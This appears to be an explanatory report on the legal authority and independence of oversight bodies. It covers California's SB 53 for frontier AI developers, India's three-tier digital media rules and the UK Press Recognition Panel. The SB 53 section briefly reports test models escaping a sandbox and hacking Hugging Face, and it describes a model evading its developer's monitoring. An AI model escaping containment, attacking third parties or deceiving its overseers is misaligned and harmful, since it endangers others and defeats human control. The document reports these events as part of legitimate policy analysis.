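# Independence and legal authority of bodies that oversee AI developers' safety disclosures

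## What oversight bodies do and how their authority is tested

In many industries the first layer of regulation is private. Newspapers, stockbrokers and accountants have all written their own codes of conduct and paid for bodies to enforce them, while the state kept some distance. A private body that writes and enforces rules for an industry, usually with the industry's money, is called a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). Its supervisor is the government agency that can approve, change or reverse what it does. An oversight body supervises an industry's own regulators, auditors or rules, and is distinct from the firms that regulate themselves. In a tiered structure, firms police themselves, an industry body or auditor checks them, and a public body oversees both.

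Public oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is recent. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, write their own safety rules, test their own models and largely report on themselves. Several governments have set up public bodies to oversee this self-regulation, or plan to. A firm will eventually object to something such a body does. It can then argue that the law never gave the body the power it used, or that the people who run the body have a stake in the outcome. A body may have clear legal authority but lack independence, or the reverse.

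### Safety disclosures and the path of an incident report

Overseers work mainly from safety disclosures, the documents about risk that a developer publishes or files. There are four main kinds. A framework is a standing document on how a company will find and limit dangerous capabilities across its models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A model report covers a single model and is published at or before its release. Companies usually call it a system card or model card, and SB 53 requires the larger developers to include summaries of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. An incident report describes something that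 went wrong. An audit result is an outsider's finding on whether the company followed its framework.

Only the audit result comes from outside the company, and American states have been slow to require audits. SB 53 does not require them, but Illinois will require one every year from 2028, as Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes in a survey of the new state laws.

If engineers at a frontier developer in California find that a model in internal use has been evading their monitoring, they must first decide whether this is a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. The law recognises four kinds: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass; loss of control that causes death or injury; and deception by the model against the developer's controls, outside a test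 designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The developer must report a qualifying incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

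In a full tiered structure, the report would next go to an auditor or industry body, which could compare it with the company's logs and framework and perhaps order a remedy under the industry's own rules. California has no compulsory tier of this kind, so the report goes straight to the Office, which must review it and may pass it on to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The Office cannot fine anyone. Only the Attorney General can sue a large developer for reporting late or not at all, for up to $1 million per violation. A judge decides whether the event met the definition only if the Attorney General sues. The report is exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office must produce only an anonymised yearly summary, beginning in January 2027.

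The best-known incident so far did not take this path. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not reach the attack, probably because of how the law defines an incident. Three of the four definitions require a death, an injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, and the fourth requires deception of the developer, whereas the victim here was a third party. Attorney General Rob Bonta used other laws instead. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he served an investigative subpoena in September and sued on 16 November, and his office said that OpenAI had left detailed questions unanswered. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over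 Hugging Face hack* gives the grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, neither of which is specific to AI. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

The state could therefore act even without a reporting duty, but the dispute reached a court four months after the event and rested on general terms such as "unfair". A filing with a deadline might have given an agency the basic facts within weeks.

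### The four questions

Challenges to an oversight body's authority, in whatever industry, tend to turn on these questions:

1. Does a statute or other valid instrument grant this power?
2. Does a public authority keep control over any private body that uses it?
3. Who appoints the members, who pays them, and who can dismiss them?
4. Who can reverse a decision, and does that happen before or after the decision takes effect?

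The grant of power comes first because a body without it gains nothing from good appointments or a generous right of appeal. An act is *ultra vires* (Latin for "beyond the powers") when it exceeds the powers the law gave the body or rule-maker, and a court will hold it invalid even if it is sensible.

An English case about protest shows how the review works. The Public Order Act 1986 lets the police impose conditions on a march that may cause "serious disruption to the life of the community". In 2022 Parliament let the Home Secretary make regulations about the meaning of that phrase, and in 2023 she extended it to cover hindrances that were merely "more than minor". The campaign group Liberty challenged the regulations. In *National Council for Civil Liberties v Secretary of State* (2025), the government argued before the Court of Appeal that the minister could choose any linguistically tenable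 definition. Lord Justice Underhill did not think this one was tenable, since "serious" connotes a high threshold and "minor" a low one. Even if it had been, he wrote, Parliament was unlikely to have let a minister lower a threshold that balances the right to protest against the convenience of others, with criminal penalties attached. Public Law Project (2025), which had intervened on Liberty's side, reported that the court dismissed the government's appeal.

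The regulations were invalid even though both Houses of Parliament had approved them in draft. The minister who made them did not have the power to lower the threshold to "more than minor", whether or not doing so was good policy. Parliament itself had lawfully used that phrase in a definition in a 2023 Act.

The Office of Emergency Services would face the same problem if it tried to extend SB 53 by regulation to attacks like the one on Hugging Face. The Act lets the Office designate equivalent federal reporting rules and has another department recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it does not let either of them redefine an incident. The Legislature would have to do that, and OpenAI has asked for an amendment. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes a proposal to require monitoring, during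 training and evaluation, for conduct that could bypass a third party's security.

### How the legal systems differ

Courts in India and the United Kingdom test authority in much the same way, by asking whether a subordinate rule falls within the instrument that authorises it. The Supreme Court of India (2024) set out the steps in *Naresh Chandra Agrawal v. The Institute Of Chartered Accountants Of India*, a dispute over a disciplinary rule for accountants. A court identifies the source of the rule-making power, interprets the rule, and then decides whether the rule is consistent with the power and within its scope. Many Indian statutes allow rules "to carry out the purposes" of the Act, but rules made under such a clause can only fill in subsidiary detail and cannot create obligations the Act did not contemplate. American courts interpret the statute for themselves and, even where the grant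 is clear, may then have to decide whether the Constitution allows Congress to give that body the power. European Union law adds a step, because under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the Union has only the powers that its member states have conferred on it by treaty. A regulation made under the treaties can then confer particular powers on the European Commission or an agency, and the Court of Justice can annul a measure for lack of competence. An EU overseer's power therefore depends on both a regulation that grants it and a treaty article that authorises the regulation, and a challenge can succeed on either point.

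On 28 June 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled its 1984 *Chevron* decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a case about a federal fisheries rule. Under *Chevron*, a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was permissible, even if the judges would have read the statute differently. The Court held in *Loper Bright* that the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies act and how courts review them, requires judges to use independent judgment in deciding whether an agency has stayed within its authority. An agency's view can still inform that judgment, especially where it rests on technical facts, but it does not bind the court.

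It would be easy to read too much into this. Congress can still give an agency discretion, and where the best reading of a statute is that it has done so, the court's job is to fix the boundaries of that discretion and check that the agency reasoned properly inside them. Review of an agency's policy choices and factual findings remains deferential. One of the Court's own examples is close to the present subject. A nuclear safety statute requires notice of any defect that could create a substantial safety hazard "as defined by regulations which the Commission shall promulgate", and those words hand the definition to the regulator. A federal AI statute with a clause like that would leave its agency a good deal of room to say what counts as a reportable incident. A statute that spoke only of "serious incidents" would leave the meaning to the courts, and possibly to years of litigation. (*Loper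 Bright* interprets a federal Act and governs federal agencies. State courts review bodies such as California's under state law.)

*Governing AI Without Agencies*, an article from George Washington University Law School, argues that recent Supreme Court doctrine has weakened US agencies so much that private, structured self-regulatory organisations (SROs) will become a primary means of governing AI in the near term. That forecast may well be right, but an SRO that rests on agreement alone binds only the firms that join. Antitrust law, which is central to the article's analysis, also limits what competitors may agree among themselves. If Congress makes membership compulsory, someone will challenge the SRO's power and ask who in government controls it.

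### Two kinds of independence

American courts answer that challenge with the private nondelegation doctrine, the rule that a private body may help regulate only if a government agency keeps authority over it. One reason for the rule is conflicts of interest. The Supreme Court has warned that a few businesses with power over the rules may have interests opposed to those of others in the same trade (Congressional Research Service, *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, 2026). But government control has problems of its own.

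An oversight body can be independent from industry, meaning that its members, staff and money are free from the influence of the firms it oversees, or independent from government, meaning that ministers or the President cannot instruct or dismiss its members. Reforms that strengthen one kind of independence often weaken the other. If a minister appoints the board and the treasury funds it, the firms lose influence, but the board has reason to worry about what the minister wants. Replacing the treasury grant with a levy on the firms removes one way for the minister to apply pressure but may give the firms one, particularly if a handful of them pay most of the levy and can threaten to leave. Protecting members from dismissal limits political interference, but it also makes it harder for politicians to remove a member who has grown too close to the industry. Some measures avoid this trade-off,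 such as a ban on members holding shares in the firms they oversee, although such a ban may leave fewer eligible candidates who understand the technology.

In the United States, an oversight body's independence can weaken its legal authority. The Federal Communications Commission appoints the board of the private company that administers its telephone subsidy fund, approves the company's budget and sets the final contribution rate. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2025 because the company was subordinate to the Commission. A private AI overseer with its own funding and a board outside officials' control would appear free of politics, but that independence would make it easier to challenge in court. Public overseers face a related difficulty because the Constitution prescribes how officers with significant federal authority take office, to keep them accountable to elected officials.

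Public funding does not guarantee independence from industry. The Los Angeles Times reported that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this funding helped turn a multi-billion-dollar state deficit into a surplus. A body funded from the state budget therefore depends indirectly on the firms it oversees. The Attorney General still sued, which is some evidence that a state-funded office can act independently, but California's voters elect him separately from the governor, and an appointed board might have been more cautious.

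### Reversal, challenges and rulings

The value of a right of appeal depends on when the appeal happens. If a public agency must approve a private body's decision before it takes effect, the agency is clearly the one deciding, at least in form. If the penalty applies at once and the agency can only reverse it later, the firm may have settled or lost its market before its appeal is heard. Federal appeals courts have divided over the US horseracing authority partly on this point. With AI, either arrangement can cause harm. If a developer is ordered to withhold a model for six months and the order is reversed in the seventh, most of the damage to the developer has already been done. Delaying the order until every appeal is finished, however, could leave a dangerous model in use the whole time.

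The form of a legal challenge also affects how much a judgment settles. A facial challenge is a claim that a law is invalid in all or nearly all its applications. According to the Congressional Research Service, a challenger in the US must show that "no set of circumstances exists under which the Act would be valid", so a single lawful application can defeat the claim. An as-applied challenge is a narrower claim that the law is invalid as used against a particular party on particular facts. A firm that an oversight body punishes can therefore still bring an as-applied challenge after a facial challenge has failed. A successful challenge may also invalidate only part of a law. SB 53, for example, has a severability clause, under which the rest of the Act stands if a court strikes out one provision.

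Rulings can be interim or final. An interim ruling preserves the position while the case continues, and a judge usually bases it on a provisional view of the merits and of the harm that waiting would do. Under SB 53's whistleblower provisions, for example, an employee who alleges retaliation can ask for temporary relief by showing reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The order lasts until a court or agency determines the matter or until a date the court sets, and the employee may still lose the case. A final ruling decides the claim at that level of court but can be appealed. In Liberty's case, the first court quashed the protest regulations in May 2024, and the government's appeal kept the question open for almost another year. An interim order suspending an overseer's powers may prevent the body from acting for as long as the case lasts, even though no judge has yet held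 that it lacked those powers.

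## India's three-tier rules for digital media

In February 2021 India's central government set up a tiered system for regulating online news and streaming video, and within six months a court had suspended its core provisions. The government had made the rules under an existing Act instead of asking Parliament for a new one, and much of the litigation since has been about whether the Act allowed that. The courts have also asked whether government officials should be judging the press at all, a separate problem that is harder to fix.

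### From the publisher to the ministry

The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021, were made under the Information Technology Act 2000. Part III of the Rules applies to publishers of news and current affairs, such as news portals and agencies, and to publishers of "online curated content", such as films and series on demand. It does not cover printed newspapers or their online replicas. Rule 9(1) requires these publishers to follow a Code of Ethics, and rule 9(3) sets up three levels to enforce it. At Level I, each publisher regulates itself. At Level II, self-regulating bodies formed by publishers hear complaints. At Level III, the central government runs an "oversight mechanism".

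The main body at Level III is the Inter-Departmental Committee. Under rule 14, which the Bombay High Court reproduced in *Nikhil Mangesh Wagle vs Union Of India* (2021), the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting sets up the committee, and an officer designated under the Rules chairs it. Seven ministries have named seats, among them Home Affairs, Defence and External Affairs, and the ministry may add other organisations and outside experts. The committee hears complaints after the lower levels have decided them or failed to do so in time. The ministry can also refer complaints to it directly. The committee may recommend a warning, a compulsory apology, a disclaimer or, to prevent incitement to certain offences, the deletion of content. The ministry then issues the order, with the approval of its Secretary, the senior civil servant in the department.

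Suppose a reader complains that a news site was unfair in a story about a defence contract. The site and the self-regulating body both reject the complaint. A committee that includes a representative of the Ministry of Defence then hears it and recommends an apology, and the Secretary approves the order. Nobody from outside the government takes part in the last two steps unless the ministry has chosen to add an outsider to the committee.

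In an emergency, Rule 16 lets the Secretary order content blocked without hearing the publisher. The matter must go to the committee within 48 hours, and the Secretary makes the final order after the committee's recommendation. The official who ordered the block therefore also reviews it, after the content has gone offline.

### The Bombay order

The company behind The Leaflet, a legal news site, and the journalist Nikhil Wagle challenged the Rules in the Bombay High Court. On 14 August 2021, Chief Justice Dipankar Datta and Justice G.S. Kulkarni took a provisional (*prima facie*) view of the case and suspended rules 9(1) and 9(3) until a final hearing.

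The government had relied on section 87 of the IT Act. Section 87(1) lets it make rules "to carry out the provisions of this Act", and section 87(2) lists particular subjects, two of which mattered here. Clause (z) covers procedures and safeguards for blocking content under section 69A, which allows blocking only on listed grounds such as national security, public order and friendly relations with foreign states. Clause (zg) covers guidelines for intermediaries, the companies that carry or host other people's content. Intermediaries must follow those guidelines to keep their "safe harbour", the immunity section 79 gives them from liability for what others post.

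Neither clause mentions a code of ethics for publishers. A news site is not an intermediary for articles it commissions and edits itself, and a duty to be fair or tasteful is not a blocking procedure. The judges concluded that rule 9 appeared to be *ultra vires*. They also doubted that the general words of section 87(1) could authorise the rule, because in their view the IT Act is not meant to censor internet content except through section 69A.

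The Code's contents further weakened the government's case. For news, the Code adopted the Norms of Journalistic Conduct, written by the Press Council of India under a 1978 Act, and the Programme Code for cable television, which rests on a 1995 Act. The court quoted the preface to the Norms, in which the Press Council wrote that the sanction behind them is moral and depends on the journalist's conscience. Under the 1978 Act, the Council can do no more than warn, admonish or censure a newspaper or journalist, or disapprove of their conduct. But under rule 14, a breach of the same Norms could lead to a compulsory apology or to deletion. The judges found it "incomprehensible" that subordinate legislation could turn a breach of moral standards into a ground for such action. The Press Council could recommend the Norms to online journalists, and Parliament could perhaps make some of them binding,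 but a ministry could not do so under an Act on a different subject.

The Programme Code was an even poorer fit. One of its provisions restricts criticism of individuals, and the judges thought that a writer who followed it fully could not criticise anyone's conduct in public life. They held provisionally that rule 9 also infringed the constitutional right to free speech, because its terms were so broad that a writer might be punished without crossing any limit on speech that the Constitution permits.

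The court declined to suspend several other provisions:

- It left rule 14 alone because the ministry had not yet formed the committee, and told the petitioners that they could return when it did.
- It refused to suspend rule 16, since the emergency power matched one in rules of 2009 that the petitioners had never objected to, and its grounds came from section 69A.
- It did not suspend rule 7, which strips intermediaries of their safe harbour if they break the Rules, because Wagle had not shown that he was an intermediary.

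Rule 9(2), which keeps publishers liable for breaking any other law, also stayed in force. The court suspended the publishers' duty to follow the Code and the rule that established the three levels. This left the committee with little to enforce, but the court never ruled on its composition.

### The government's defence

Additional Solicitor General Anil Singh, for the government, asked the court to presume the Rules valid until a final hearing. He argued that the case was not urgent because no committee existed and nobody had taken action against the petitioners. He said that 97% of some 1,800 digital publishers had not challenged the Rules, and treated this as acceptance. He also argued that the central government had the power to legislate on the subject, and that the electronics ministry, which administers the IT Act, could delegate Part III to the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting.

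The argument about urgency had some force, and the court accepted it for rule 14. The other arguments do not answer the objection. Publishers may stay out of court because litigation is expensive or because they do not expect enforcement, and in any case their silence cannot widen what a statute authorises. The argument about delegation covers which ministry may run Part III but assumes that the IT Act authorises Part III. The judges accepted the presumption of validity as the general rule but held that a court may suspend a rule that is plainly outside its parent Act. They distinguished the Supreme Court decision that Singh relied on because it concerned an amendment to a banking statute, passed after many depositors had lost money.

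### The Madras concern about independence

The musician T.M. Krishna and the Digital News Publishers Association challenged the rules in the Madras High Court. In September 2021 that court raised the concern that a government mechanism for overseeing the media may rob the media of its independence. The Bombay judges had touched on a similar concern when they wrote that writers could be "hauled up for anything if such committee so wishes", but they objected mainly that the government lacked the power to make rule 9. The Madras court's concern would remain even if the government had that power.

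Parliament could give rule 9 the legal authority it lacks with a short amendment to the IT Act, adding a section that allows a binding code for online publishers and a matching entry in section 87. The free speech objection would remain, since an ordinary Act must also comply with the Constitution. If Parliament also enacted rule 14 word for word, the committee would be on firmer legal ground, but the same officials would still sit on it and decide complaints about coverage of their own ministries.

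Fixing a lack of independence requires a different body, one whose members ministers neither choose nor dismiss, and a process in which the ministry does not make the final decision. Parliament might well create such a body by statute, but its independence would come from its design. Independence would not supply legal authority, either. If the government amended the Rules to replace the committee with a panel of retired judges, the change would address much of the Madras High Court's concern, but the panel would still have no basis in section 87.

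This second defect is more serious for some complaints than for others. If a parent objects to the age rating of a streaming series, no ministry has much at stake, and a committee of officials may be as fair as any other. The committee also only makes recommendations, and the courts can review the ministry's orders. These safeguards are less reassuring for news. When an article is about the government, the Secretary who makes the order serves that government, and a small news site may comply because it cannot afford to sue.

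### The fact-check unit

Under rule 14 the government would have an interest in some of the complaints, but a 2023 amendment to the same Rules gave it an interest in every case. Rule 3(1)(b)(v) let the government set up a fact-check unit to identify online information about its own business that was "fake or false or misleading". A platform that left flagged content up risked losing its safe harbour. The government could already publish corrections, but the amendment created a legal risk for platforms that ignored them, which left those platforms little reason to defend a user's post.

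The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and other media associations challenged the amendment in the Bombay High Court. The two judges hearing the case disagreed with each other, so it went to a third, Justice A.S. Chandurkar, who refused interim relief on 11 March 2024. On 20 March the government formally established the unit by notification. Millennium Post's *SC urges balance* (2026) reports that the unit was under the government's Press Information Bureau. The Supreme Court of India (2024) suspended the notification on 21 March.

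In his final opinion on 20 September 2024, Justice Chandurkar found the amended rule unconstitutional, although he had refused to suspend it in March. He held that it was vague and broad, and could have a chilling effect on both individuals and platforms, as reported in Business Standard's *SC to hear Centre's plea against HC order striking down IT rules*. With a majority now against the rule, a two-judge bench formally struck it down.

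One problem was that the Rules did not define "misleading", which a better draft could fix. But the High Court also found that the rule effectively made the government "a judge in its own cause", in the words of Hindustan Times' *SC to decide legality of Centre’s Fact-Check Unit, flags content damaging nation*. A definition would not change that, because even with a precise test for a false statement about, say, unemployment, the government would still be the one applying it to its critics.

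The government appealed. At a hearing on 10 March 2026, Solicitor General Tushar Mehta told the Supreme Court that the rule was not meant to curb satire or criticism. Even if he was sincere, a platform has to respond to what the rule allows a future official to do. *‘Paramount importance’* (Saxena, 2026) reports that senior advocate Arvind Datar, on the other side, repeated the High Court's point that nobody knew who was staffing the unit. The court also heard that rules notified in 2025 had made the unit redundant.

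Chief Justice Surya Kant seemed somewhat sympathetic to the government's aim. He called the conduct of some platforms dangerous and said false content was "damaging the nation". His bench admitted the appeal but did not restore the rule, and listed the case for a hearing by three judges after six weeks. No judgment in the appeal has been reported.

### The pending cases and a new draft

The challenges to the three-tier structure have moved more slowly. In July 2021 the government asked the Supreme Court to halt the High Court cases while it considered the government's request to combine them. The court refused, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Bombay High Court*, so the Bombay court was able to issue its order. On 22 March 2024 the Supreme Court transferred the petitions to Delhi to avoid contradictory judgments. Seven months later the Delhi judges agreed to hear the challenges to Part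 III first, according to SFLC.in's *Constitutional Challenges to the Information Technology Rules, 2021*.

The courts had not decided the challenges by the start of 2026. In November 2024, the Delhi High Court sent the parties in the lead case, *Foundation for Independent Journalism v. Union of India*, back to finish their written pleadings. Its order lists The Leaflet, Wagle, Krishna and the Digital News Publishers Association among the petitioners. On 8 January 2026, the court transferred all 24 matters before it to another bench, one without Justice Tejas Karia. The order gives no reason. Before he became a judge, Karia had represented WhatsApp, one of the petitioners, at the November 2024 hearing, and the rule against judging one's own cause would require him to step aside. No reported ruling since then decides whether rule 9 is valid.

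The Supreme Court halted four High Court cases on 22 July 2026, according to The Wire, whose publisher is the lead petitioner in Delhi. The four cases are part of a newer dispute about Sahyog, a government portal for sending takedown notices to platforms, and none belongs to the Delhi group. One is a later petition by Kamra, separate from the one about the fact-check unit.

In March 2026, without waiting for the courts, the government published draft amendments that would extend rules 14 to 16 to news posted by ordinary users and require intermediaries to comply with the electronics ministry's advisories, guidelines and codes of practice. The ministry called the changes "clarificatory and procedural". The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, said the government should respect the courts' interim protections and go to Parliament instead of making rules that may exceed the Act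 (The Tribune, *Union Government proposes IT Rules amendments, IFF warns of expanded executive control*).

The provision on advisories would again use a rule to make advice binding. The government has a better textual argument this time, because section 79 requires intermediaries to observe the guidelines that the government prescribes. But "prescribe" ordinarily means to lay down in rules, and section 87(3) requires the government to put its rules before both Houses of Parliament, which can annul them. An advisory could take effect without that check. The provision was still a proposal on 22 August 2026, but an official said that the ministry might bring it into force separately from the rest of the draft, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

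## The UK Press Recognition Panel and the regulator IMPRESS

The Indian rules gave government officials the final decision on complaints about the press. Eight years earlier, the United Kingdom had tried to keep ministers out of press regulation while having a public body, the Press Recognition Panel, check the industry's self-regulators. The panel has approved one regulator, IMPRESS, and its decision was upheld in court. Most large publishers have refused to join IMPRESS.

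### A Charter instead of an Act

The Leveson Inquiry followed public concern about phone hacking and other alleged illegal conduct by parts of the press. In November 2012, Sir Brian Leveson, the judge who led it, recommended a voluntary, independent self-regulator and a separate body to certify that the regulator met set standards. He wanted legislation to give the certifying body its authority. The government instead used a Royal Charter, which the monarch grants under prerogative power. The Media Standards Trust, a charity that had preferred legislation, wrote on the media law blog Inforrm (2013) that the government had proposed a charter to ease the newspapers' concerns.

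Most newspapers were not reassured, and the industry drafted its own charter. A committee of the Privy Council, the monarch's formal advisers, rejected that draft in October 2013. One reason, according to a post on Inforrm that month, was that neither the industry's proposed recognition panel nor the regulator it approved would be independent enough. Newspaper groups then asked the High Court to block the government's version. The court refused, and the Privy Council sealed the Charter hours later, on 30 October, according to The Guardian's *Press regulation royal charter given go-ahead by the Queen* (2013).

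Under the *Royal Charter on Self-Regulation of the Press* (2013), the Press Recognition Panel decides whether a self-regulator meets 29 criteria and must recognise any that does. It reviews a recognised regulator after two years and then every three years, can withdraw recognition on three months' notice, and reports to Parliament on how the system is working. The panel is not a regulator and says it "cannot tell any press organisation, publisher or regulator what to do".

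Under the criteria, most of a recognised regulator's board must be independent of the press, and no serving editor may sit on it. The regulator must hear complaints free of charge, be able to dictate where a correction appears, and offer cheap arbitration of legal claims such as libel. For serious or systemic breaches, it must be able to fine a publisher up to 1% of the publication's turnover, capped at £1 million. It must not have the power to prevent publication.

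### Keeping editors and politicians off the panel

The panel's Board has a chair and four to eight other members. Current and former editors are ineligible, as are news publishers, ministers and members of the Commons or the devolved legislatures. A member of the House of Lords is eligible only after five years without an official party affiliation. A former MP may sit on the Board but may not work for it.

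The Commissioner for Public Appointments, an official who monitors how people get public posts, chose an independent committee to appoint the first members. Since then the Board has selected its own recruits. An appointment is valid only once the Commissioner has published confirmation that the process was fair, open and merit-based. When the panel recruited two members in 2024, the Commissioner delegated this check to Owen (2024), the chief executive of the Civil Service Commission. Members serve for five years, with a possible extension of three. The Board can dismiss a member only by a two-thirds vote, and only if the member is unwilling, unable or unfit to serve. (The panel's website describes the vote as unanimous, but the Charter requires two-thirds.) Ministers therefore cannot appoint or dismiss members. The drawback is that the Board chooses its own members, and the outside check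 covers only the selection process.

The Exchequer funded the panel for its first three years. Under the Charter, the panel should then recover the cost of applications and reviews from the regulators, within caps that began at £300,000 a year for an application and £220,000 a year for a periodic review. A regulator owes the fee whether it passes or fails, so the panel does not lose that fee by refusing recognition, although without a recognised regulator it would have nobody to charge for reviews. If the panel runs out of money because of litigation or an unforeseen event, it can ask the Exchequer for more, but the Exchequer decides how much is necessary. The government therefore has some influence over the budget, which would matter most if someone sued the panel.

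Two-thirds of those voting in each House of Parliament and every member of the Board must agree to any amendment to the Charter. The Scottish Parliament must also approve, by the same majority, any change within its competence. Publishers had wanted more protection, and the industry's rejected charter would have required unanimous consent from the panel, the regulator's board and every publishing trade association, according to Burrell's *Press regulation*, an annotated draft in The Independent.

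### The costs rule

Parliament used the Crime and Courts Act 2013 to give publishers a reason to join an approved regulator. Section 34 protects members from exemplary damages, which courts award in addition to compensation, to punish the defendant. Section 40 concerned legal costs and was potentially far more expensive for publishers.

In England the loser of a lawsuit normally pays most of the winner's costs. Section 40 would have changed this for publishers that could reasonably have joined an approved regulator but had not. If a property developer sued such a newspaper for libel and lost, the court would have had to order the newspaper to pay the developer's costs. The reasoning was that a member would have offered cheap arbitration, so a publisher that stayed outside had forced the claimant into court. A publisher that had joined would generally not have had to pay the claimant's costs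 even if it lost. Both rules had exceptions for disputes that arbitration could not have resolved and for cases where another order was "just and equitable".

Section 40 could not apply until the panel had recognised a regulator, which it did when it approved IMPRESS on 25 October 2016. Ministers still had to bring the section into force, but the approval brought the costs rule closer to taking effect for every newspaper in the country, including those with no connection to IMPRESS.

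### The challenge to IMPRESS

The News Media Association (NMA), the publishers' trade body, asked the High Court to quash IMPRESS's recognition. When the court heard the case in June 2017, IMPRESS regulated 22 publishers with 37 publications, some of them very local. The large publishers had set up the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which covered about 90% of the national, regional and local press by circulation and did not intend to seek recognition. Lady Justice Rafferty and Mr Justice Popplewell rejected all six of the NMA's grounds in *News Media Association v Press Recognition Panel* (2017).

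The NMA first argued that IMPRESS had too little support among publishers to count as a self-regulator. The judges found no minimum size in the Charter, which states numbers or proportions expressly where it requires them. They also thought a minimum would defeat the scheme. Recognition was meant to attract members, so it made little sense to require them all beforehand, and a large part of the industry could have disabled the incentives by boycotting any regulator it disliked.

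Two further grounds concerned money. IMPRESS received most of its funding from the Independent Press Regulation Trust, which existed to pass on money from the Alexander Mosley Charitable Trust. Max Mosley and his son were two of the Mosley trust's four trustees. Mosley had campaigned for tighter regulation since 2008, when the News of the World published photographs of him that he objected to. In 2016 he gave £200,000 to Tom Watson, the Labour Party's deputy leader and a critic of Rupert Murdoch.

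Under criterion 6, funding "should be settled in agreement between the industry and the Board". The NMA argued that the money must therefore come from publishers. The judges held that only agreement was necessary, and that IMPRESS's members gave it by signing up. In 2016 the NMA had told the panel that the industry should pay for the regulator "or at least" agree how to fund it. Leveson had written that an industry-established regulator "must be funded by its members", which counts against the court's reading. The judges took him to be contrasting private money with public money, and added that he had accepted outside help with start-up costs. They accepted that all four years of the grant could count as a start-up period. Their better argument was that the legal test comes from the Charter, not from Leveson's report.

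The NMA then argued that reliance on Mosley's money deprived IMPRESS of independence, or at least of the appearance of it. The panel's staff had advised the Board that a funder might influence a regulator, or damage it by threatening to withdraw, and that the risk depended on the safeguards. The intermediary trust already had £3 million on deposit. It could cut the grant at ten days' notice, but only if it reasonably believed that the money was no longer needed or if continued funding had become impracticable. The Board concluded that these terms protected IMPRESS well enough against material influence.

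The judges applied the ordinary legal test for apparent bias, which is whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias. The suggestion that directors might subconsciously want to please their donor came "nowhere near" meeting that test. The same reasoning would also exclude nearly every applicant, whether funded by the industry, the government or a charity, because almost anyone able to fund a press regulator may one day be the subject of a news story.

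That seems right as a matter of law. The Charter expressly provides that the industry's own financing of a regulator is not improper influence, and IPSO also depends on its funders. Its publishers agreed a new funding settlement in 2024, according to IPSO's *10 years of regulated journalism*. But a regulator can pass a test for bias and still depend on one donor to survive. The contracts could restrain Mosley during the four years of the grant but could not oblige him to renew it. The judges expected membership fees to grow as the incentives took effect.

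The remaining grounds were weaker:

- **Impartial directors.** Martin Hickman, a member of the IMPRESS board, had written a book with Watson that was highly critical of News International, Murdoch's newspaper company. The criterion requires directors who can act fairly "in the view of the appointment panel", and the judges held that the Press Recognition Panel did not have to form a view of its own. Hickman could withdraw from any case that involved the company.
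- **The standards code.** IMPRESS had adopted the industry's Editors' Code while it consulted on a replacement. The NMA said the panel should have assessed the code IMPRESS meant to use, but the Charter itself anticipates the Editors' Code as an initial code, and the panel could review the new one later.
- **Editors on the code committee.** The Charter provides that the committee "may" include serving editors, and the judges declined to read this as "must". An editor from openDemocracy, a news site outside IMPRESS, sat on it anyway.

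The court reviewed the panel's reading of the criteria much more closely than its judgements. It interpreted the criteria for itself and gave no sign of deferring to the panel. For Hickman's appointment, it asked only whether the panel could rationally find that a competent appointment panel might rationally have chosen him, a finding that is very hard to challenge. On funding, it noted that nobody accused the panel of applying the wrong approach, and found that the panel had examined the safeguards "scrupulously". The judges also doubted that the NMA could rely on concerns about other directors that it had never put to the panel. If a recognition body consults widely and records its reasons, its decisions are therefore difficult to overturn, at least if it has read its own criteria correctly.

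The NMA obtained permission to appeal but dropped the case two days before the hearing. The government had by then promised to repeal section 40, which the NMA gave as its reason for settling, according to Press Gazette. No higher court has ruled on how the judgment treated funding.

### The repeal of section 40

Ministers never brought section 40 into force. Legal Futures' *Press panel pleads with government to introduce legal costs incentive* reported that the panel called this "political interference" and complained that it left publishers with few incentives to join. The Conservative government said the section could have a chilling effect on press freedom. Parliament repealed it through the *Media Act 2024* (2024), which it rushed through before the general election, and the repeal took effect on 24 July 2024. Section 34 remains in force, but courts can award exemplary damages only for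 outrageous disregard of a claimant's rights, so protection from them is worth little to most publishers.

The two-thirds majorities and the Board's veto protected the Charter, but the costs rule was in an ordinary Act, which a simple majority could repeal. Parliament could therefore remove most of the practical value of recognition by the panel without altering the panel's membership, funding or powers.

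The large publishers stayed with IPSO or handled complaints in-house. The News Media Association's *NMA Granted Leave to Appeal Against Decision to Approve PRP’s Recognition* called IPSO's system "effective and robust" and repeated the association's prediction that no significant publisher would join IMPRESS. The panel's *PRP Annual Recognition Report* (2025), by contrast, said that IPSO fails the requirements for independence, impartiality and effectiveness.

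### The objection to state-backed recognition

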